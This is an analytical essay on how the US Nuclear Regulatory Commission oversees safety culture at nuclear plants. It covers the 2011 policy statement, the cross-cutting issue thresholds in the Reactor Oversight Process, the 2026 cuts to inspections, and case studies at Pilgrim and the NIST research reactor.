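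But the NRC had already made this kind of judgement at Davis-Besse, where it carried out a series of safety culture inspections before letting the plant restart in March 2004. In the owner's survey the previous November, about 17 per cent of workers thought managers cared more about cost and schedule than about resolving safety and quality problems. The NRC saw significant improvement but was unsure whether it would last. It is hard to say whether 17 per cent is too many, which supports the NRC's complaint about subjectivity. Even so, the NRC learned things from the survey that it could not have learned from inspecting equipment.

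Objective measures can also mislead. Boyd pointed out that Davis-Besse had green ratings on all 17 of the NRC's performance indicators just before workers found the hole in the lid. Subjectivity therefore seems a strong argument against punishing a company for its culture, but a weaker one against examining that culture.

Houghton also welcomed the statement's position that licensees have the main responsibility for safety. The worry is that under a culture rule, a company would try to match the NRC's idea of a good culture and stop looking for its own weaknesses. But licensees are also responsible for their pumps and pipes, and few people think the NRC should therefore leave those unregulated.

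Leaving safety culture to the licensee also has a mixed record. An industry proposal called for plants to assess their own culture and for the NRC to give up its assessments. In response, Boyd wrote that problems identified in 2004 at Palo Verde in Arizona had persisted for years, and the California Energy Commission concluded that the plant's self-assessment had not been enough to correct them.

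The objection that regulators should not manage plants overlaps with this one, but it is more about competence and accountability. Robert Link of AREVA, a company that made nuclear fuel, told the commissioners that the NRC should not try to regulate how a business is managed. An official who tells a plant how to organise its engineers may know less about them than the plant's managers do, and would share the blame if the change went wrong. Much of this objection falls away if the regulator watches a culture without prescribing one, a distinction GAO made. Managers who know what the NRC is watching will still tend to organise the plant around it, but the same is true of any inspection.

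The variety of licensees was another difficulty. Maher doubted that one policy could fit both reactors and biotechnology laboratories. But the NRC could have written a rule for reactors alone, and Boyd suggested separate directives for each major type of licensee. Maher also thought that "safety over competing goals" could cause trouble in an emergency, when strict radiation safety might do more harm than the radiation. Wording like this is riskier in a rule than in a statement of expectations.

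Apostolakis asked Garde whether the NRC was ready to regulate safety culture. She said it would have been if it had chosen to, but that she now wanted to see the policy statement tried. If an accident showed that the statement had failed, a rule would be the next step to consider. This was a reasonable compromise among people who had spent years agreeing on a text, but it meant waiting for the kind of accident that a rule would be meant to prevent.

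Before the vote, Lochbaum told a Connecticut newspaper that the NRC should enforce regulations that ensure safety instead of encouraging "unreliable traits" that might lead to it (The Day's *NRC to adopt safety culture policy*). In 2014 he argued that, because nothing in the policy statement is mandatory, a plant with none of the nine traits is as acceptable to the NRC as a plant with all of them.

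### How the statement can still matter

Lochbaum is right about the statement's legal force, but a plant with none of the traits would soon be in trouble for other reasons. An NRC spokesman told The Day that when inspectors see a pattern of behaviour that conflicts with a good safety culture, they raise it with the plant, and the pattern can affect the plant's overall standing.

Under the NRC's inspection manuals, which the staff revised in 2006 after a 2004 decision by the commissioners, inspectors consider whether a failure has a cause related to culture. Investigators do the same after a serious event. The manuals are written for inspectors, not licensees, but licensees have good reason to care about them because poor results bring more inspections. This practice began five years before the policy statement, so the statement deserves little of the credit and probably contributed mainly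 a common vocabulary.

The arrangement works least well for plants whose performance still looks good. McKenna found that the NRC could identify possible weaknesses in these plants' culture but sometimes struggled to get the licensee to act before performance declined. GAO had described much the same problem in 2004. One of the review's options for addressing it was to assess every plant's culture every two or three years, which comes close to the routine inspection that the commissioners had refused.

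Some of the traits also overlap with binding rules. Information that a licensee gives the NRC must be complete and accurate, so part of safety communication is a legal duty. The NRC's quality-assurance regulations require reactor licensees to find and correct conditions that threaten quality, and to prevent serious ones from recurring. This covers much of the trait called problem identification and resolution. The NRC also bans retaliation against workers who raise concerns. It has no comparable rule requiring people to respect one another or keep a questioning attitude.

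The NRC can go further by issuing an order to a particular licensee. In a confirmatory order, the licensee agrees to a list of actions, often to settle a case about violations, and those actions become legally binding. They can include duties about the company's culture that no general rule imposes. Boyd reports that in January 2008 the NRC ordered Southern California Edison to carry out a series of tasks to improve the safety culture at its San Onofre plant. That September, the NRC found new cases of workers without adequate procedures and of repairs that did not address root causes. Eight months is a short time to change a culture, but the case suggests that the NRC can more easily make a company carry out such tasks than make its culture improve.

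The statement did not change between 2011 and the end of 2025. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and guidance (Executive Order 14300). The NRC still presented the 2011 text as current on its web page about the policy, last reviewed on 1 December 2025, and did not mention the order there (NRC's *Safety Culture Policy Statement*). The commissioners could withdraw the statement more easily than a regulation, because withdrawing it would not normally require a formal rulemaking.

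## How ordinary inspections look for signs of a weak culture

Since the policy statement gives the NRC no power over a plant's culture, the agency learns about culture mostly through its ordinary reactor inspections. Inspectors record failures, assign each one a cause, and count how often each kind of cause recurs. If the count stays high for long enough, the NRC tells the licensee it is concerned. In 2026 the NRC simplified the list of causes, cut inspection hours, and raised the threshold for recording a failure.

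### Inspectors, colours and columns

According to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the Reactor Oversight Process (ROP) began in April 2000 and divides safety into seven "cornerstones". Four concern the reactor: preventing events that start accidents, keeping emergency systems ready, keeping the barriers around the fuel intact, and preparing for emergencies. The other three cover radiation doses to workers, radioactive releases to the public, and security.

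At least two NRC inspectors, called resident inspectors, are based permanently at each plant. They walk through the buildings, watch the control room and read the plant's own problem reports. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to examine subjects such as engineering and radiation protection. Together they carry out the baseline programme, which every plant receives however well it performs. The licensee also reports performance indicators each quarter, such as the number of unplanned scrams (rapid reactor shutdowns).

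Each inspection finding and indicator gets a colour. Green means very low safety significance, and White, Yellow and Red mean progressively more. The NRC uses the colours to place the plant in one of the five columns of the Action Matrix, which sets the agency's response. The table follows the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), the chapter of the inspection manual in force since 14 May 2026.

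| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the licensee identified itself | Baseline inspections only |
| 2 | Any other White results | Also inspects the licensee's analysis of the causes |
| 3 | One Yellow result | Makes a larger inspection, which also considers whether safety culture contributed |
| 4 | Two or more Yellow results, or one Red | Makes a much broader inspection, including of safety culture, and considers orders |
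| 5 | Unacceptable performance overall | Does not allow the plant to operate |

For 2025, the NRC placed 90 of the 95 reactors in Column 1 and the other five in Column 2, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. Green findings never move a plant to another column, however many it has. Counting the causes of these findings is therefore the main way that many small failures can lead to a formal response from the NRC.

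### How a finding gets its cause

Suppose a mechanic at a nuclear plant refits a bearing on an emergency cooling pump from memory and misses a step in the procedure. Two weeks later the pump vibrates badly in a routine test, and the operators take it out of service for three days. A resident inspector reads about it in the corrective action program, where the plant's staff log problems and track repairs.

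At this point the inspector has an "issue of concern", something that could affect safety and deserves a closer look. The law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) that an issue of concern becomes a "performance deficiency" if the licensee failed to meet a requirement or standard and could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause. The missed step meets both conditions.

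The inspector then decides whether the deficiency is more than minor. The licensee has to correct even a minor deficiency, but it does not become a finding and is not included in the count. This deficiency is more than minor because the pump could not have run in an accident, so it becomes a finding. A set of questions about risk then determines the finding's colour. If a second pump could have done the same job for those three days, the finding would probably be Green.

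The last step is to identify the cause. The NRC sorts causes into three cross-cutting areas, so called because they can affect any of the cornerstones. The first, human performance, covers how people plan, supervise and carry out work. The second, problem identification and resolution, largely matches the trait of that name. The third, safety conscious work environment, matches the trait about raising concerns.

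Until 2026, inspectors also had to choose a more specific cause, called a cross-cutting aspect. There were 14 aspects for human performance, six for problem identification and resolution, and three for the work environment. For the pump, the obvious choice was failure to follow a procedure, but there were also aspects for a confusing procedure, insufficient training and the lack of a supervisor, any of which might have applied. The NRC's staff acknowledged that analyses of many events point to several aspects, which made the choice subjective in some cases.

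Inspectors now choose only the area. Every explanation in the previous paragraph falls under human performance, so there is much less to argue about. Some cases are still hard to classify; for example, if the plant had made the same mistake a year earlier and its repair programme had failed to prevent a repeat, the finding could belong under problem identification and resolution instead.

### When causes add up to a theme and an issue

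One mechanic's lapse is very weak evidence about a plant's culture, so the NRC looks for repeated problems. Its regional offices count each site's findings twice a year, once for January to December and once for July to June. If enough findings share a cause, the site has a cross-cutting theme.

The NRC has used three sets of thresholds. To compare them, suppose the invented plant has 15 findings with cross-cutting causes in a year. Ten are in human performance: six failures to follow procedures, three cases of complacency and one of poor training. Five are in problem identification and resolution: four poor evaluations of known problems and one late repair.

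| Rules | Findings needed for a theme in 12 months | Result at the invented plant |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2015 | Four with the same aspect | Two themes: following procedures (six) and evaluating problems (four) |
| 2015 to May 2026 | Six with the same aspect, or 20 in human performance, or 12 in problem identification and resolution | One theme: following procedures (six) |
| Since May 2026 | 20 in human performance, or 12 in problem identification and resolution | No theme: the totals are ten and five |

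The area totals can also catch a plant that the original rule would have missed. A site with 21 human performance findings spread across the 14 aspects, with no more than three in any of them, would have had no theme before 2015 but would have one now. Its culture might well be worse than that of a plant with one persistent bad habit, because its staff are making many kinds of mistakes. But 21 such findings in a year is a lot, and the plant with one bad habit is now much less likely to reach the threshold.

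When a theme first appears, the NRC only mentions it in its assessment letter and reviews what the licensee is doing about it. If the theme appears in a second consecutive assessment, the regional office mentions it again and considers a further check. If it appears in a third, the office opens a cross-cutting issue, which is a formal statement of concern. The NRC introduced this wait in 2015. Themes about workers' freedom to raise concerns have special criteria and must last for four assessments.

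Because the periods overlap by six months, three assessments cover two years. A site with 20 human performance findings between July and December, and none before or after, would have a theme in two assessments but not in the third. The NRC therefore opens an issue only when a problem lasts, which is sensible if the aim is to detect culture rather than a bad few months. The drawback is that the oldest findings are about two years old by the time the NRC opens an issue.

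The count is also per site, not per reactor. A site with two reactors will tend to produce more findings than a site with one, but both face the same threshold of 20.

An open issue does not change a plant's column. The regional office sets criteria for closing it and follows the licensee's progress. If the issue is still open at the next assessment, the office can ask for a written response, a meeting or an assessment of the plant's safety culture. After that, senior NRC officials may meet the company's board of directors. The NRC opens issues largely on the basis of a count, but the office can close one while the count is still above the threshold if it has confidence in the licensee's efforts.

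### What ten years of counting produced

In June 2025, NRC staff reviewed this system for the commissioners in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (SECY-25-0045). The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to look for more efficient ways to inspect. In May 2025, President Trump also ordered the agency to revise the ROP to reduce "unnecessary burdens".

The staff counted 18 themes across the country since 2015. Sites had crossed the threshold for an area 12 times and for a single aspect six times. Only two cross-cutting issues followed, one about the freedom to raise concerns and a recent one about human performance. The staff then applied the original threshold of four to the findings from the same years and got 89 themes. About half lasted for only one assessment, and only two licensees had the same theme for more than two assessments in a row.

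The staff concluded that licensees were correcting these problems without the NRC having to open an issue. That may be right, but the numbers would look similar even if licensees had done nothing. A plant that averages two or three findings a year with the same aspect will sometimes have four by chance and usually fall back below four the next time. To tell whether licensees' corrections caused the drop, the staff would have to compare plants that acted on a theme with plants that did not.

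The assigned causes may also have been slightly unreliable for sites near the threshold, where they mattered most. The staff reported that inspectors and licensees put more effort into choosing the right aspect as a site approached that point. A licensee with five findings under one aspect had a reason to argue that the sixth belonged under another. The staff did not report that anyone had distorted the results, but a system that gives each failure only one of 23 causes is open to this kind of pressure.

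### Keep it, simplify it or abolish it

Both inspectors and licensees had criticised the programme. Some inspectors thought it had too many aspects and that its thresholds were too high for it to be effective. Other critics thought it added nothing to licensees' existing monitoring and wanted the NRC to drop it. The staff put three options to the commissioners.

The first option was to leave the programme unchanged. Everyone understood it, and licensees were already entering the causes of findings into their corrective action programs before they became themes. But the NRC would keep spending time choosing between overlapping aspects, and critics would still see little value in the result.

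The second was to drop the 23 aspects and record only the three areas. This would leave less room for subjective judgement and save time. But licensees would no longer get a specific cause to work on, since "human performance" could mean tired operators, confusing procedures or too few workers. The staff thought this a minor loss, because licensees analyse the causes of their failures anyway.

The staff's other argument for the second option is weaker. Sites had crossed the area thresholds twice as often as the aspect threshold, which the staff took to suggest that area totals are a stronger indicator of cultural problems. But how often a site crosses a threshold depends on where the NRC sets it. If the NRC had required five findings per aspect instead of six, it would have identified more themes, but the aspects would have been no better as evidence of culture.

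The third option was to abolish the programme. This would save the effort that goes into findings of very low significance, and the programme had produced only two issues in a decade. But the staff pointed out that it was the only part of the ROP that tracked signs of safety culture. Without it, the NRC would be less likely to notice a decline early, and licensees might track causes less carefully. The NRC could partly compensate by relying on its inspections of corrective action programs and on industry assessments that its inspectors can read under an agreement with INPO.

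The staff recommended the second option. They believed problems in the cross-cutting areas had often been the root cause of serious trouble at plants, and they cited an earlier NRC analysis that had linked themes to later decline. They had also considered two other ideas. One was to sort findings by the ten traits in the common language, but choosing among ten traits would take about as long as choosing among 23 aspects. The other was to have licensees do the counting and the NRC check it, but that would only have moved the work to the licensees.

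In a memorandum of 26 January 2026, the commissioners agreed with the staff and told them to re-evaluate the thresholds for a theme "or propose another objective means" of identifying one. The inspection manual has included the three areas since 14 May, with the existing totals of 20 and 12 unchanged.

### White findings

In the same decision, the commissioners changed how White findings count. Previously, three White results in the same broad area of performance put a plant in Column 3. Now a plant can have any number of them and stay in Column 2. White findings that the licensee itself identified no longer count in the Action Matrix, although inspectors still review what the licensee did about them.

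The second change should encourage licensees to look for their own problems, as a good safety culture is supposed to do. The staff estimated that licensees had found about 20 per cent of White findings in the previous ten years, though inspection reports did not always make this clear. The staff also planned to give licensees credit for more Green findings that resulted from their workers' questioning attitude. This is one of the few ways the ROP directly rewards one of the traits.

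The first change weakens the oversight of culture. In Column 3, the NRC judges for itself whether safety culture caused or significantly contributed to a plant's problems, but the Column 2 inspection has no such objective. The staff acknowledged this loss and suggested that inspectors could use a separate procedure on the freedom to raise concerns. That would fill only part of the gap, since workers may feel free to speak and still be complacent.

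The change may make little difference in practice. No plant had reached Column 3 by accumulating White results since 2015, and only two had entered it for any reason since 2016. But for the same reason, the change will save the NRC very little. The old rule would have mattered mainly for an unusual plant that kept having moderately serious failures, and such a plant is a good candidate for a closer look at its culture. The NRC can still step outside the Action Matrix in such a case, but officials now have to decide to do so.

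### Fewer inspection hours

On 25 March 2026, the commissioners approved broader changes to the baseline programme. Morgan Lewis's *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) called them the most substantial since the ROP began. The staff's proposal, including related changes to security inspections, cut yearly inspection hours at a typical two-reactor site by 38 per cent, from 2,018 to 1,245. Most of the new procedures took effect on 1 July.

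The cuts reduce inspection hours by 30 per cent for reactor safety and 56 per cent for emergency preparedness. Hours for the category that includes problem identification and resolution fall by 49 per cent, from 327 to 165. That last cut matters for culture because inspections of how plants find and fix problems had produced 972 findings in ten years, more than under any other inspection procedure. The staff also recommended fewer hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, the problem at Davis-Besse.

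The NRC's staff had wanted to abolish the large team inspection of problem identification and resolution held every two years. Of the 972 findings, 12 were White, and the team inspections had found none of those 12. After direction from the commissioners, the NRC kept the team inspection but narrowed its scope. It now takes place every three years with two fewer inspectors, according to the NRC's *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (2026).

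The NRC argues that plants have earned the reduction. Its staff compared several measures across the life of the ROP:

- The yearly number of accident precursors, events or faults that bring a plant measurably closer to core damage, fell by about 60 per cent in 25 years.
- Since 2020, reactors have had about half as many scrams a year as in the ROP's first five years, despite a slight rise in 2023 and 2024.
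- The average number of findings worse than Green has been about 70 per cent lower since 2015 than it was from 2000 to 2014.
- The average number of indicators worse than Green fell by 86 per cent between the same two periods.

Baseline inspection hours had fallen by only about 7 per cent since 2000. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in a press release that the changes "right-size our oversight program" (NRC, 2026).

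The precursors and scrams are the best evidence here because they depend much less on inspectors' opinions. They suggest fairly strongly that American reactors run more safely than they did in 2000, but give less indication of why. The staff attributed much of the drop in serious findings to modifications that made any given equipment failure less dangerous, and some of it to changed thresholds for security findings. A plant with better equipment can have fewer serious findings even if its workers are no more careful than before.

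The improvement also happened under the old level of inspection, so it can't show what will happen with a third less. The staff wrote that one disadvantage of their proposal is that the NRC might be slower to identify early signs of declining performance and might miss some hidden faults. They plan to review the effects by December 2028. The NRC suspended some of its routine checks on the ROP, including the annual report to the commissioners, while it worked on the ADVANCE Act (the NRC's *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (2026)).

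### Why a fixed count is now harder to reach

The new test for what is more than minor, in force since 18 May 2026, may affect the count more than any other change. A deficiency now generally has to have had some actual impact to be more than minor. An error that shut down the reactor or made an emergency system unavailable still counts. An error that only made such an event more likely is usually minor, and so is one that reduced a system's safety margin but left it able to work. Morgan Lewis gives the example of a deficiency that left an emergency system operable without repairs or other special measures, which inspectors now screen as minor.

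The staff had reasonable grounds. The old test was open to interpretation, and NRC regions had applied it so differently that the number of Green findings varied widely between them. The gap peaked in 2013. The agency gave its inspectors new guidance and training in 2015, and the gap narrowed. But the effect of one round of training fades as inspectors leave, and later surveys still found inconsistency. A test based on actual impact should be easier to apply consistently.

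But it fits badly with a system that looks for signs of a weak culture in small failures. If a mechanic skips a step, the lapse reveals as much about the plant's habits when nothing happens as when a pump fails. At Davis-Besse, before anyone knew about the hole, an inspector who wanted to write up the rust-coloured deposits might have struggled to show that they had impaired anything.

The NRC expects the new test to produce fewer findings of very low significance, according to its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The staff had warned the commissioners that having fewer findings could affect cross-cutting issues. The NRC's regional office for the Midwest, which oversees Davis-Besse, did not concur with the proposal. The NRC has not published the formal objection, which concerned the new screening test.

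If findings fell in proportion to inspection hours, a site would need enough failures to have produced about 32 human performance findings a year under the old programme to reach 20 under the new one. If the stricter test then removed a quarter of the remaining findings, it would need about 43. For problem identification and resolution, the threshold of 12 would be equivalent to about 19 findings under the old programme, or about 26 if the stricter test also removed a quarter.

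The effect of the shorter hours is probably smaller, because the staff tried to cut inspections that seldom found anything, and some failures come to light without an inspector. The quarter is only an illustration, since nobody yet knows how many findings the new test will remove. But both changes reduce the number of findings, and the thresholds of 20 and 12 date from 2015, when inspectors had more hours and recorded smaller failures. Another recent change, which has a similar effect, lets inspectors drop a question of very low significance when it is unclear whether the licensee broke any requirement.

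In 2015, the NRC raised the number of findings that a site needed in one aspect for a theme from four to six. In the same year, its new guidance began to reduce the number of Green findings. Together, these changes may partly explain why the programme has produced so few themes since then, which makes it hard to treat their rarity as evidence of good culture.

One remedy would be to lower the thresholds in line with the expected number of findings. The NRC could instead use a rate, such as findings per hundred hours of inspection, or compare each site with the national average. The comparison would adjust automatically whenever inspectors recorded fewer findings, but it would label some plants the worst even if all were doing well. Inspectors could also count minor deficiencies by area without treating them as findings, though this would bring back some of the paperwork the NRC is trying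 to remove.

The commissioners' instruction to re-evaluate the thresholds allows any of these. The NRC had not changed the thresholds by 28 August 2026. Its inspection manual's contents list from that date (NRC, 2026) still listed the 14 May version of the chapter that sets the totals at 20 and 12.

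## What the regulator does once a plant's performance has fallen

When the NRC opens a cross-cutting issue, it warns the licensee but leaves the plant in the same column of the Action Matrix. A Yellow or Red result moves the plant to a worse column, and the NRC then asks directly whether safety culture was part of the cause. The worse the plant's performance, the less the NRC relies on the licensee's own answer.

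### Columns 3, 4 and 5

In Column 3, the licensee must analyse what went wrong, and the NRC expects it to consider whether weaknesses in its safety culture caused the failure or contributed significantly to it. Inspectors check this analysis under procedure 95002. According to the passage McKenna quotes, the NRC should evaluate the licensee's safety culture if the licensee overlooked a cultural weakness that could reasonably have been an important cause. The NRC can also ask the licensee for an independent safety culture assessment.

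The NRC inspected the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi after a Yellow result in 2020. The company had already brought in outside assessors. NRC inspectors reviewed the assessors' work and still found weaknesses that the company should have considered, including a poor record of using lessons from earlier events.

"Independent" has a fairly weak meaning here. The assessors must have no authority over or responsibility for the areas they examine, but they can work for the same company, at its headquarters or another plant. A third-party assessment is stricter, because nobody on the team may belong to the licensee's organisation.

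When a licensee has made an independent safety culture assessment at the NRC's request, inspectors spend 50 to 60 hours checking it under procedure 40100, *Independent Safety Culture Assessment Followup* (2025). They look for departments with low response rates or unusual scores, which a site-wide average can hide. They may read the script for the licensee's focus groups but should not sit in on them, since staff might say less in front of an inspector. Afterwards, they ask staff what they remember of the assessment and whether they thought it was independent.

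Inspectors should focus mainly on what the licensee did about the results. If people in one department seem afraid to speak up, for example, a short training session is not normally enough. The NRC warns its inspectors that some cultural changes take several years, so early on they can only check whether the plans are sensible and have begun to work.

For a plant in Column 4, the NRC expects the licensee to commission a third-party assessment. The NRC also carries out its own assessment under procedure 95003. It may use the third party's results in place of its own assessment, but only after its staff have validated the assessors' methods and work and the licensee's analysis of causes. The licensee's senior managers normally have to explain their plans to the commissioners within six months.

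After inspecting a Column 4 plant, the NRC must issue a confirmatory action letter listing what the licensee has promised to do. The plant stays in Column 4 until inspectors confirm that the licensee has met the conditions in the letter, even if the original findings are closed by then. The NRC can then keep some of the extra oversight in place for up to two years. It can also take stronger steps, including a formal demand for information or an order, which can shut the plant down.

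In Column 5, the NRC no longer has reasonable assurance that the licensee can or will operate safely, so it orders a shutdown. One possible reason is that managers have repeatedly failed to deal with earlier serious concerns. This comes close to a judgement about culture, although the NRC bases it on what the managers did. The licensee again needs a third-party assessment, and the commissioners meet its senior managers to discuss what must happen before the plant restarts. If a plant in serious trouble has already shut down, the NRC can instead put it under a special panel that works through a restart checklist.

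All these meetings are with managers. The NRC lists a meeting with the board of directors as a last resort for persistent cross-cutting issues. Waiting until then seems a little late, since the causes of a plant's decline can lie much higher in the company than the people who run the site.

### How assessors study a plant's culture

*Guidance for Conducting an Independent NRC Safety Culture Assessment* (2025), an attachment to procedure 95003, describes how the NRC does its own assessment. Trained safety culture assessors do the work under a senior lead, as part of the larger inspection team. They look for attitudes and behaviour shared across a group, because one worker's carelessness is weak evidence about the group's culture.

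The assessors begin by reading documents, including the plant's analyses of its failures and any culture assessments from the past five years. To see what the company rewards and spends money on, they also read managers' bonus terms, a sample of staff performance reviews with the names removed, and minutes of budget meetings. They disregard low morale or dislike of a particular manager unless it contributes significantly to a weakness in safety culture.

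The NRC picks the members of each focus group at random from a single department, such as maintenance or engineering. Two different assessors lead the sessions with each department. If a department is too small for two groups, the assessors can combine it with another or interview its staff individually. They usually interview control room operators one or two at a time. Anyone else who wants to talk can contact the team. The assessors promise that, as far as possible, they won't attribute what they hear to individuals.

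The assessors also watch people at work and study how the plant handled particular events. In meetings, for instance, an assessor might count how often supervisors mention deadlines and how often they mention nuclear safety. The team does not survey the workforce, because the commissioners ruled that out in 2004, but it can examine the licensee's own surveys.

At least two assessors must independently examine each of the ten traits, using at least two methods. Suppose maintenance workers in one focus group say that supervisors hurry them through safety checks, and a second assessor hears the same from another group. Observers then find that supervisors mention the schedule in nine briefings out of ten and safety in three, and workers are praised for speed in their performance reviews. The team can say with some confidence that maintenance has a weakness in leadership. If only the first group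 had complained, the team would need more interviews or observations before reaching a conclusion.

The assessors end with written statements about which weaknesses contributed to which failures. Three patterns concern the NRC most:

- senior managers who act against any of the traits
- a critical department, such as operations, that is weak in several traits
- weaknesses in several traits across most departments

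Using two people and two methods protects well against one assessor's hunch or a badly worded question, but much less well against a mistake that the whole team shares. All the assessors use the same list of traits and know that the plant has failed. The NRC makes these broad assessments only after performance has declined, so it has no comparable results from plants in good standing. A normal plant might have a fair number of the same weaknesses.

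### Pilgrim, 2013 to 2019

Entergy's Pilgrim plant, a single reactor on the Massachusetts coast, had repeated operational failures and unplanned shutdowns starting in 2013, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC Issues Confirmatory Action Letter for Pilgrim Plant Corrections* (2017). Two of its performance indicators turned White, which was enough to place it in Column 3 under the rules of the time. The plant also had two cross-cutting themes, but the NRC's regional office decided that neither justified opening a cross-cutting issue. A later internal review found that the office had followed the rules and explained its reasons properly.

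Entergy then failed to correct the problems behind the two indicators within a year. In August 2015, NRC inspectors judged the plant's handling of its own problem reports to be marginal, and the agency moved Pilgrim to Column 4 that September.

The NRC carried out the main inspection in three parts: in January 2016, in April 2016, and during three weeks on site between November 2016 and January 2017. Because Pilgrim's corrective action program had been weak for so long, the NRC focused on that program and on safety culture. Inspectors found several cultural weaknesses that Entergy had failed to identify and address before the plant reached Column 4. Entergy had since done its own evaluation, which the NRC team considered comprehensive, and had found causes at its corporate level as well as at the plant. The team thought the planned remedies could work if Entergy carried them out properly.

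The NRC concluded that several of the plans contained no specific actions to address the behaviour behind the plant's "degraded nuclear safety culture", the Worcester Business Journal reported. Diane Turco, who campaigned for Pilgrim's closure, called it reckless to let the reactor run in these conditions for a third year.

The NRC published its report in May 2017 and issued the confirmatory action letter on 2 August, nearly two years after Pilgrim's move to Column 4. It completed five follow-up inspections and closed the letter on 4 March 2019, according to the NRC's *Pilgrim, Column 4 Activities, Inspections, and Other Milestones* (2019). Pilgrim went straight from Column 4 to Column 1. Entergy's *Pilgrim Nuclear Power Station Returned to Normal Regulatory Oversight* says the plant went through thousands of hours of extra reviews and inspections in two years.

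Entergy permanently shut Pilgrim on 31 May 2019, 88 days after the plant returned to Column 1. The company had loaded the reactor's last fuel in the spring of 2017, so most of the recovery took place at a plant it already planned to close. The NRC got Entergy to keep working on the plant's problems almost until the shutdown, even though the company then had little commercial reason to do so. Pilgrim closed too soon for anyone to find out whether the improvement would have lasted.

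The NRC got a more thorough answer at Arkansas Nuclear One, another Entergy plant that reached Column 4. The company had already found cultural weaknesses in its separate analyses of several failures, and the NRC team's concerns prompted it to look for a connection between them. It concluded that managers had not paid enough explicit attention to safety culture, which had made it harder for them to see the overall decline.

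### The research reactor at NIST

The NRC can use the same method outside power stations. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, has a reactor in Maryland that supplies neutrons for experiments. On 3 February 2021 the reactor exceeded its temperature limit and some of its fuel melted. In March 2022, after a special inspection, the NRC reported seven apparent violations. It attributed the accident to poor procedures, poor training and weak safety culture, and found faults in NIST's own analysis of the causes.

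The Action Matrix applies only to commercial power reactors, so the NRC negotiated a settlement with NIST and made it binding in a confirmatory order of August 2022. The order required a third-party assessment of safety culture. Quinn, Coyle and colleagues carried it out between January and June 2023 and reported it in *Independent Third-Party Nuclear Safety Culture Assessment* (2023). It covered the reactor's operations, radiation protection and safety staff. The five analysts had more than 240 years of combined nuclear experience, and a behavioural scientist advised them.

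The team began with an anonymous survey of 79 statements, which 96 per cent of the invited staff completed. The scores were much higher than those the team had seen at power plants with average performance. They were suspicious because fuel had melted at the facility two years earlier, and because many people, including several managers, had given the same number for all or nearly all of the statements.

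The team then held 23 individual interviews and 14 focus groups, and the answers were considerably less favourable than in the survey. Over 90 per cent of survey respondents had said that they basically understood the term "nuclear safety culture", but of more than 50 people the team spoke to, only two recognised that it had to do with behaviour. Many confused it with ordinary workplace safety. Several people described relations between the reactor's operators and its instrument technicians as possibly toxic.

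The interviews may have exaggerated the problems, because staff knew that the assessors were looking for weaknesses. But a survey in which people give the same answer 79 times is no better a guide. If NIST had relied on the survey alone, the organisation would have seemed healthier than a typical power station.

The team rated the culture as a whole "Marginally Effective". It also reviewed nine programmes that support safety, such as training and the system for correcting faults. It judged three marginally effective and six not effective, mostly because they were new or unfinished. Lack of money was one of the most serious limits on improvement, because the reactor's operators had too much paperwork and NIST could not pay for enough outside help. When the team asked staff what the facility needed most, the most common answer was more operators.

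These results are useful but cover only part of the institution. The assessment left out the scientists who use the neutrons, even though Quinn and colleagues wrote that these groups needed to adopt the same safety culture standards. Scientists waiting for experiments probably have as much reason as anyone to want the reactor running, so the assessment may have missed a source of pressure on the operators. The assessors were also power-industry veterans who used that industry's list of traits. They may therefore have expected more formal programmes than a small research reactor needs, though they recommended scaling the fault-correction system to the reactor's size.

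The NRC authorised the reactor to restart on 10 March 2023, the day the survey closed and about three weeks before the main round of interviews. The finished assessment therefore could not have influenced that decision.

### The NRC's verdict on its own oversight

In March 2023, a team of NRC staff reported on how well safety culture oversight had worked since 2006. According to McKenna's summary, it is highly effective for plants in Column 4, mostly effective in Column 3 and partially effective in Columns 1 and 2.

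This ranking is less informative than it looks because the reviewers judged the columns against different objectives. In Column 4, the objective was for the NRC to have a structured process for assessing culture, which it clearly has. In Columns 1 and 2, the NRC had to get licensees to act before performance declined significantly, which is much harder. The NRC might have done worse in Column 4 if the reviewers had asked whether its assessments made plants safer.

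Five plants had gone through an NRC culture assessment under procedure 95003 since 2006: Palo Verde, Browns Ferry, Fort Calhoun, Arkansas Nuclear One and Pilgrim. None had later returned to Column 3 or 4. The reviewers took this as evidence that the process, including the culture assessment, had helped the plants deal with their underlying problems.

Two of the five plants had little time to relapse. Pilgrim had less than three months, and Fort Calhoun closed in 2016, less than three years after it restarted.

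Those three plants might well have avoided a relapse anyway, partly because few plants enter Column 3 at all. Only two entered it for any reason between 2016 and the middle of 2025, when the country had about 95 reactors. The three plants have eight reactors. At the national rate, there would be roughly an 85 per cent chance that none of the eight entered Column 3 in those years, with or without a culture assessment. The true chance may be lower, because a plant with a bad history is probably more likely than average to relapse, but three successes would still not be very surprising. The NRC had also made Column 3 harder to enter in 2015, by requiring three White results in the same area instead of two.

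Plants also tend to improve after their worst years, whatever the regulator does. The review describes two plants that entered Column 3 in 2010 and 2012 and showed no sign of lasting cultural problems. They recovered without a full NRC culture assessment and stayed out of Column 3 for the next ten years.

The best evidence for the assessments comes from two other plants that entered Column 3 in 2008 with open cross-cutting issues. Inspectors decided that the licensees had correctly identified the cultural causes, so the NRC did not evaluate the culture itself. Both plants were back in Column 3 in 2010. By 2011 one was in Column 4 and the other, evidently Fort Calhoun, was under the special process for plants that have shut down. After the full Column 4 treatment, neither plant's performance declined again.

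This comparison is better because each plant had both kinds of treatment. But the second treatment also included far more inspection, promises that the NRC checked, and a lot of attention from senior managers. Any of these could explain the recovery. It seems that the whole package helps, but that nobody knows how much of the benefit comes from studying culture.

The review is more convincing where it is critical. In every Column 4 case the team examined, the NRC's failure to get the licensee to act early on its safety culture was a contributing factor. At Browns Ferry, the NRC had used every available option for addressing long-standing cross-cutting issues without achieving lasting improvement.

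### Proposals to step in earlier

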